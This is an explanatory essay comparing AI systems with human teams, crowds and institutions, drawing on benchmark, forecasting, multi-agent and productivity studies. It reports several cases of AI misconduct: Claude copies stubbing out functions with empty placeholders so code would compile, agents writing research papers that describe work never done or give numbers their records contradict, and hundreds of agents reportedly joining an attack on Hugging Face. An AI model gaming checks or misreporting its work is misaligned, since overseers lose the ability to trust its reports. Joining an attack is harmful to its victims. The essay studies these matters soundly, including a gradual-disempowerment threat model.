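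The contrast with people may be too strong. The human range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same 568 questions. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from bad luck rather than from similarity between forecasters. The formula also counts opinions without measuring how accurate each one is. A sufficiently accurate AI could forecast better than ten independent people even if adding more copies of it didn't help.

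In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The formula needs correlations, so these agreement rates can't be used in it. But the researchers did calculate correlations in another test, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. At that level, 20 models are worth about 1.5 independent raters. This may again overstate the problem, because the researchers treated people's ratings as correct. Those ratings are subjective, and an odd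 one makes all the models look wrong together.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, consulting a second company's AI will help less as models improve. The pattern may be harmless, because a very good model might be marked wrong mainly on questions whose official answer is wrong, in which case good models would be agreeing on the truth. The researchers' figures don't separate such cases from real errors.

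Voting can't help when every voter is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Each of the 160 had nine wrong answers to choose from, and on some questions every model chose the same wrong answer.

Shared mistakes also make AIs less reliable at checking each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work, models less accurate than the marker got marks that were too high, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the marker's own.

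### Dividing the work instead of voting

The formula for *n*<sub>eff</sub> applies to averaging several answers to the same question. If a million copies each translate a different contract, they produce a million translations, however correlated their errors are. The formula therefore doesn't undermine Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies, as long as the copies work on different tasks.

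Correlated mistakes still affect the quality of the work. If a model misunderstands a legal term, the mistake will appear in every contract that contains the term. A million human translators would probably make more mistakes in total, but they would make different ones, so a court case over one contract would not cast doubt on all the others.

When many copies search for a solution, the process is partly like voting and partly like dividing the work. If a computer can check proofs automatically, a thousand copies can each attempt a proof and only one has to succeed. Extra attempts help to the extent that the copies fail for different reasons. If every copy lacks an idea the proof needs, all thousand will fail.

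### Teams of up to four

How well the work divides also decided the results in Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (a different Kim). The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare a single agent with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. Some teams worked separately and pooled their results at the end, and others debated as equals. Others had a coordinator that handed out the work and checked it, and in some of these the members could also talk to each other directly.

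Each team had the same total number of working steps as a single agent, so the single agent could take more steps than any team member. In effect, the experiment compares running more copies with letting one copy think for longer. The table shows how the weakest and strongest kinds of team did relative to one agent.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Weakest kind of team | Strongest kind of team |
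|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about its regulators and a third looked at its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and did none of them in depth.

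The Minecraft tasks could not be usefully divided among agents. To make a wall from blocks of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Amdahl's law alone would predict no gain from extra agents on such a task. The teams did worse than a single agent because they had to split a fixed budget and use part of it on messages.

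Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people will presumably give the better models harder ones. A more capable model improved results under every arrangement. Performance rose steadily with the models' scores on a general index of ability, with no sign of levelling off within the range tested. (The index measures what a model can do, so this doesn't show how much compute each improvement cost.)

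An owner with idle chips can add copies without taking anything away from the first one, so the experiment puts teams at a greater disadvantage than a data centre would. The worst results also came from teams that pooled their answers without comparing them or voting, which is a poor method for any team. The researchers tested each arrangement on only 20 to 100 tasks per set. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

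*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of AI agents that built web applications together. Its title comes from a well-known book which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, presumably because agents had more to tell one another. This measure doesn't show whether twenty agents would have built a better application than eight.

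### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

A much larger team succeeded in May 2026 on a job that was unusually easy to divide. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used copies of Claude to translate Bun, a popular program he had created for running JavaScript code, into another programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

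He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for the other copies to follow. He then tried the method on three files. In each workflow, one copy wrote code, two others reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would release the same memory twice, a serious fault that the automatic checks had missed.

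Copies of one model can catch one another's mistakes if they have different instructions and information, but the copies working on Bun didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Evidently, both the copies that wrote this code and the copies that reviewed it missed the difference. Most of the protection against shared mistakes came from Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and don't depend on any AI's judgment.

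The copies also got in each other's way. About two minutes into the main run, one copy set aside unfinished work in a shared folder, another brought it back, and then a command erased unsaved changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies among four folders. Later he wanted the code to compile (be translated into a form the computer can run), and Claude achieved this by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He added one rule to the reviewers' instructions and the problem was gone within hours, whereas he would have had to persuade human programmers one by one.

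Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 690 days of work at 230 working days each. The 64 copies ran for 11 days, which comes to at most 704 days in total. On his estimate, a copy running around the clock did about as much per day as an engineer, and the project finished about 30 times faster because so many copies worked at once.

The estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The job also suited copies unusually well, because the program's design already existed, most files could be translated separately, and the tests showed when the work was done. A team inventing a new program would have had none of these advantages.

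Sumner watched his copies closely and kept correcting their instructions. But METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, so AI agents can evidently act together in large numbers without anyone planning it.

### A city of minds, or a wall of stupidity

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect machine intelligence to grow mainly through groups like these. In a March 2026 essay in *Science*, they picture it growing "like a city" rather than as a single enormous mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the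 economy.

They foresee eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for these agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because everybody knows what a judge or a jury is supposed to do, whoever fills the role. They think AI agents will need similarly well-defined roles. They also worry that governments will make policy to prevent a single godlike machine that may never exist.

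Their study of reasoning models supports part of this. It suggests that a clash of viewpoints improves reasoning, but the clash took place inside one model. The finding therefore supports letting one copy think longer as much as it supports building a society of copies. The results of Kim, Gu and colleagues also pose a problem for the essay. Small teams did no better on average than one agent given the same compute. Adding a coordinator, the sort of structure Evans and his co-authors recommend, greatly improved performance in financial analysis but worsened it in Minecraft.

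The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He accepts that people achieve more together than alone, but says that groups also make people stupider. He cites falling returns on spending in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with size. He suggests that the two effects may now roughly cancel out. On this view, humanity's past surplus of intelligence produced the knowledge that AI learns from, but neither people nor groups of AI agents could now get much further.

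Holme offers this as a possibility and says nobody yet knows which account is true. The small-team experiments don't fit a general standstill very well, because their average of nearly zero came from large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. If groups of agents did stall, they would probably do so much sooner in some fields than in others.

Holme's objection to arguing from human society at all is stronger, though he admits to having just argued that way himself. AI agents learned from people, but developers may take them in directions that no human group has gone. This objection counts against his own argument about a wall of stupidity as much as against the comparison with a city. People can't merge what they have learned or duplicate their best colleague, so the history of human groups is a poor guide to groups of AIs that can. Holme also warns against trusting promises of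 a breakthrough from people with an interest in it, and all three people who wrote the essay have posts at Google.

The comparison with a city is weakest on specialisation. A city's surgeons and plumbers spent years learning different trades. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's AI teams are often the same general model with different instructions. Such teams gain mainly from working in parallel. Developers could train real specialists and copy them as often as they liked, which would give a team the variety that copies of a single model lack.

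## Test results when AI is compared with teams

In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty people to a mathematics competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some were exceptional undergraduates and others specialists in a branch of mathematics. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems for testing AI. They could search the internet and write programs, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

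According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% that the teams solved between them.

These percentages come from small numbers. The AI solved five problems, the average team solved between four and five, and all the teams together solved eight. Most teams solved between three and six, so the strongest teams finished ahead of the AI. Between them, the teams also solved all five problems that the AI solved, so adding the AI would not have raised their combined total.

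Pooling gave the humans eight attempts at each problem, while the AI had one. It also combined knowledge that no single team had, since none included specialists in all four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). Letting the AI try each problem eight times would have helped to separate these effects. Epoch AI thinks the fairest human score for these problems is between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the AI's score.

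It also estimated that on the whole of FrontierMath, which has a smaller share of research-level problems, the average team would have scored about 30% and all the teams combined 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, when it had actually scored 19% on the full set, so the human estimates are probably too high as well. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, AI models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once. With attempts pooled on both sides, the AIs had probably caught up with the eight teams within months.

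By September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, Astra, had solved 97.6% of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. This figure can't be compared directly with the competition results, because Tier 4 is a separate set of 43 exceptionally difficult problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), and the teams worked on problems from the three easier tiers. Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. If the errors were spread evenly, about ten of the 23 competition problems had one. Still, Astra solved nearly all of a harder set, so it seems unlikely that the eight teams could have matched it in an afternoon, even together.

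### The average person and the whole panel

François Chollet, who argued that intelligence belongs to civilisation more than to single brains, also designed a well-known test of individual reasoning. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the second version with 407 members of the public. Each person worked alone for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for each correct task.

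On the puzzles selected for the final test, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at individual grids, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. Every task was solved by at least two people, so the panel as a whole scores 100%, well above the average person.

The panel was certain to score 100%, because the researchers threw out every task that fewer than two people had solved. This was a sensible way to keep the puzzles fair, but it means the score reflects how the puzzles were chosen and doesn't measure how well a group performs. Other tests of the same kind show what happens with less filtering.

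| Test | Who tried each task | Standard for the panel | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | The same two people | At least one solved it | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | About ten people found online | At least one solved it | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Two to ten members of the public | At least two solved it | 100%, after filtering |
| ARCANA | Six people | At least two solved it | 96% |

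The first row comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which adds that the two testers scored 97% and 98% on their own. The second comes from *H-ARC* (2024). *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, kept its hardest tasks, and the average person solved 69% of them. If people's failures were independent, only two or three of the 200 tasks would have been solved by fewer than two of the six people, but eight were. One of the eight depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of the six people knew. Human errors are correlated too, at least where most people lack the same piece of knowledge.

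In May 2025 the best AI models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, OpenAI listed Astra at 95.0%, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. All three are far above the average person and a little below the panel. We can also ask how many ordinary people it takes to match Astra. If each of them solves 66% of the grids and their failures are independent, three people working separately would between them solve

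$$1 - 0.34^3 \approx 0.96$$

Three strangers are a much smaller group than humanity, but they would still have to agree on whose answer was right. Agreeing is easier here than in most work, because a solver can check a proposed rule against the worked examples.

### Student teams with one computer

The teams in the FrontierMath competition were new, and the ARC-AGI testers never worked together, but the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for established teams that train together. Each team of three students shares one computer and has five hours to write programs that solve about a dozen problems. At the world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

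Pooling the university teams' answers would not have changed the result at the ICPC. Google DeepMind, whose system also took part, reported that one of the problems was not solved by any university team, so all the teams together would also have scored 11. Pooling helps when different teams solve different problems, as the specialists did on FrontierMath. ICPC teams practise the same kinds of problem for years, and at this contest the best team solved every problem that any other team did. Each team of three students shared one computer, while OpenAI could draw on data centres.

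### Forecasting against a crowd

Tests of AI forecasting often compare AI with a crowd of people, because averaging their forecasts cancels out some individual errors. The best individual forecasters are known as superforecasters. A 2015 study, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead.

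ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters were still in first place. It projected that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

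In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably already matched superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and the remaining difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' could easily have been due to chance.

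ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A computer generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May. The market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish their estimates, and they depend more on judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first named system to also rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

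A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a single AI with the median of a crowd was unfair. That objection made sense for a single language model, but it applies less to Cassi AI's system, in which several models make forecasts and another weighs their reasoning, so both sides are in a sense groups.

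A more serious doubt is whether the AI's market forecasts are its own. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines the views of many people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but *The copier line* raises the same problem and finds that none of the forecasters it tested reliably beat the crowd's price. An AI that mostly repeats the price relies on the judgement of a human crowd. Its score then shows that the crowd forecasts well, but gives little evidence of whether the AI could forecast well without the crowd's price.

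The human forecasts in ForecastBench are also getting old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for difficulty to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, according to *The copier line*, yet they carry as much weight in the overall score as 521 dataset questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a firmer answer than the July result.

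The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI with its whole community and with a smaller group of professionals. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake the community's pooled forecast by April and the professionals by mid-2027. The first date was slightly too early. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that as of May AI was getting close to the community but was still far behind the professionals.

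On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The Cup ranks entrants separately, so the winner beat each human entrant but didn't have to beat their pooled forecast. When many AIs enter, one may also come first partly through luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict contests.

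Governments and companies often need to know what would happen if they passed a law or closed a factory, which is a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on them. Experts the author spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

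### How long people get, and with what

A team's score depends heavily on its time limit. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or about 12 minutes per problem if the whole team worked on one at a time. In Ngo's notation, the contest was closer to (12 minutes, 5) than to (4.5 hours, 5). Participants who answered a survey afterwards said they had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem.

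Epoch AI thought it very possible that the teams would have done much better with more time. It cited research on machine-learning tasks in which AI systems eventually stopped improving while people kept improving. If that still holds, a short contest favours the AI and a month-long one would favour the people. But the evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and later models can stay on task for much longer.

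Tools matter on the AI side too. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, puts the player in unfamiliar games and compares the number of actions it needs to solve them with the number people need. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the company's own supporting software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use to compare models. The model was the same both times, but a change in what it could keep track of between moves raised its score by more than 37 percentage points, a larger gap than the one between the average FrontierMath team and all eight combined.

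METR measures AI progress by time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. A horizon of 16 hours corresponds to tasks that would take one skilled person two working days.

The person in METR's comparison works alone, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the AI can match what a company does in 16 hours, which for a firm of a thousand people is about eight years of one person's labour. A horizon of a month also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a team does in a month. Part of a team's work is agreeing on what to build and combining parts that different people made, and a task that one person can finish alone involves little of this. The horizon also depends on which skilled person METR times. A programmer who has maintained a program for years will usually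 repair it much faster than an equally good programmer who has never seen it, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if METR timed the maintainer.

### Research projects instead of contests

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", that designers of new tests must now give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and human experts who outperform the AI. Contests such as ICPC still have the first three, but human experts no longer outperform the AI in them. Researchers who still want tasks that people do better than AI have turned to longer ones, which are harder to mark.

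In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not see the papers, and researchers who had written each paper reviewed what the agents wrote on its question. Teams of seven and four people had spent months on the papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of AI use, plus computing for experiments.

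Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computers and running hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and produced weak negative findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

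The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications to the text instead of starting again. Shared blind spots make copies of a model poor at checking one another, but in this case the AI reviewers identified the problem and the agents failed to work out how to fix it.

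The six-day limit does not seem to explain the papers' faults, even though the human authors had months. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours early. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Better reasons for caution are the very small sample of two papers and the reviewers' possible lack of independence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also state that some of the researchers who designed the experiment are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

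A larger test from October 2026 included newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions a good one must meet. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers its records contradicted. Astra did best on this check, with 11 of its 15 papers passing.

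No human team attempted the same 15 projects, so the result compares AI with a standard that scientists set, not with human results. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and some good human papers might fail for the same reason. Astra marked the papers and also wrote some of them, which could have helped its own score. Strict marking can't easily explain the failures on honesty, though. In the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, by contrast, the agents reported their disappointing results truthfully.

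AI has had more success with research when somebody can check the answer. Mathematicians have long tried to show that prime numbers keep occurring close together, no matter how high one counts. In 2014 Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had helped to lower it to 186. This may be the nearest thing yet to an AI outdoing a large group of people over a long period. It was not a controlled contest, since Astra "helped" and could build on everything the earlier mathematicians had published. Epoch AI has since created a test that compares AI with everyone who has ever tried to solve 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were still open in August 2026.

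No published test appears to have had an AI compete with a large organisation working on one project for months. The authors that Kirgis and colleagues recruited come closest in length of work, but they belonged to teams of four and seven. Sumner's comparison of 64 copies of Claude with three engineers was only an estimate.

Cost is an obvious reason for the gap. A thousand people working for six months put in 500 years of labour, which at an assumed $200,000 a year would cost $100 million for a single result. Kirgis and colleagues' method could avoid most of this cost because it uses work people have already done for other reasons. For example, an aircraft maker that had designed a new wing in secret could give an AI the same brief and let its own engineers judge the result. But the engineers would probably have used AI in designing the wing. Even in mathematics, it is getting harder to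 find a group whose work can serve as a purely human baseline, as 25% of new preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

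## What changes when people and institutions use AI too

A mathematician who proves a theorem with an AI's help fits neither side of the usual comparison. Test designers tend to exclude such help. The FrontierMath teams could not use generative AI, and DeepMind limits its human group to 2010 technology. These rules make sense for a measurement, but outside a test, people who had to deal with a very capable AI would have other AIs to work with.

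### Tools as part of human ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and instead compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but which they still call "normal" technologies.

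They first divide intelligence into capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is how much it can change in the world. Human power has grown a great deal while human brains have stayed much the same, because most of that power comes from tools. The labourers who dug canals with spades were about as strong as the people who now dig them with excavators. If AI is another such tool, people who use it become more powerful as it improves, and comparing AI with an unaided person leaves out most of what people can do.

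They also argue that an AI can be highly capable without having much power, because people and organisations decide what it may do. Human labour would therefore still be needed. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, people and organisations would keep most of the control, and working with AI and controlling it would become a growing part of people's jobs. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan adds that invention, useful products and widespread adoption are separate stages, with a big gap between models and products. If so, a laboratory breakthrough would take time to change what organisations do.

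The thesis doesn't depend on AI staying weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, calls it strange that interest in the original essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5. It suggests that readers who came round to the essay for that reason might not have understood it.

One difficulty is the step from excavators to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brain power, and asks what they will do when machines replace that too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people will specify what AI should do and check that it does it. This works only as long as people can tell good work from bad. (A 2026 reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like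 it to be true. That may well be so, but it is no argument against the essay.)

The comparison also assumes that the AI helping people will do what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this about superhuman systems. People could rely on an older, weaker AI that they had better reasons to trust, but it would lack some of the ability that the argument depends on.

### Whether a person improves on the AI

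In principle, a person with an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone, because the person can always accept its answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone.

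A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the person insists on her own answer in a third of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair scores

$$0.63 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.27) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.07) \approx 0.83$$

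The first term covers the questions that both get right. The pair does better than the person but worse than the AI. For the pair to score above 90%, the person would have to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI.

This fits the researchers' finding, reported by MIT Sloan, that combinations of people and AI worked best on tasks that people did better than the AI and on tasks that involved creating something. When the person is better at the task, they are also the better judge of when to overrule the AI. Creative tasks usually involve more than choosing between two answers, so the person and the AI can each do a different part.

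The Living Library dates the experiments to between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have used anything like today's models. But better models may not help people and AI do better together. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who can't tell which answers are wrong should never overrule it. The human side then does as well as the AI, but only because the AI makes the decisions.

Later studies have mostly tested whether people get more done with AI than without it, which is an easier question. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several from software. In controlled experiments, programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects were 19% slower with it. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers found that they proposed about 40% more changes in the weeks when they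 used AI most, but they may have used more AI because they were busier in those weeks.

### One company's attempt to double its output

He and his colleagues followed a whole company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, and merging it makes the changes part of the program.

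The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months. This gave an estimated gain of 46%. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

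Developers produced about 12% more when they first took up AI, and about twice as much after nine months. The gain was 44% in code collections begun since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Their study suggests that people don't get the full benefit of a tool when it comes out, and that old systems limit that benefit.

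The developers also produced changes faster than their colleagues could read them. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company dealt with the rest mostly by having AI review them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
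| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same months as the 3.1-fold growth, the number of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote something rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that people would spend more of their time checking AI's work, but the work grew faster than the checking, so each change got less human attention on average.

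So far, this doesn't seem to have harmed the company. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, and changes by AI were not followed by an unusual number of repairs. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so AI was mostly reviewing AI's work, and the reviewing AI may miss the same kinds of mistakes that the AI writing the code does.

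### More code than finished software

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared what each group did afterwards. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work independently.

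The number of releases rose much less than the amount of code. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) gives different figures from the study, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tools can write more code than a task needs, but the gap between code written and software released is large in both accounts.

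The researchers attribute this to weak links, the steps that faster coding doesn't speed up. Someone still has to decide what the software should do, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. The researchers estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. It would be zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol.

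A standard formula from economics shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *A* be the amount of coding, *H* the human effort on everything else and *Y* the finished output, all equal to 1 before AI arrives:

$$Y = \left(a\,A^{-3} + (1-a)\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, and *a* is the weight given to coding. With *a* at 0.57, chosen to fit, raising coding by 180% raises output by 30%, as in the study. Unlimited code would raise output by only 32%. But if people combined the 180% increase in coding with 10% more effort on the other steps, output would rise by 42% in total. Amdahl's formula for dividing work among many workers is the same expression with −1 in place of −3, so the bottleneck here is tighter than in his formula.

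This is a simplification, and the elasticity could change as AI takes over testing and planning. Another limit lies outside the software industry. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, and better programmers can't add to them. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total app use.

The human side therefore gains less from AI than the improvement in AI would suggest, as long as people remain responsible for some of the steps. The owners of an AI face the same limit when their staff must approve its work. Any of these organisations can avoid this limit by taking people out of the slow steps, as the software company began to do with review.

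### Influence that depends on being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, people could lose control of them even if no AI ever turned against humans. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, so those who run institutions take some account of what people want.

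Suppose AI gradually does more of this work because it is cheaper or faster. Each change may be reasonable, and a company that refused might lose business to competitors. But each change also makes the institution a little less dependent on people, and workers it doesn't need have no leverage when they strike. People who have lost influence over companies may then find it harder to influence a government that gets its revenue from those companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI.

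Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less about the technology than about the incentives of those who use it. Both accounts are compatible with steady, incremental progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control because they have good reasons to want it, and think this requires no drastic policy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make organisations give control away, and think preventing this would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation. The software company fits the second account better in one respect, because it cut back human review to keep up with the volume of work. However, its managers could still restore the old rules if they accepted slower work, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs cases in which people want control back and can't get it.

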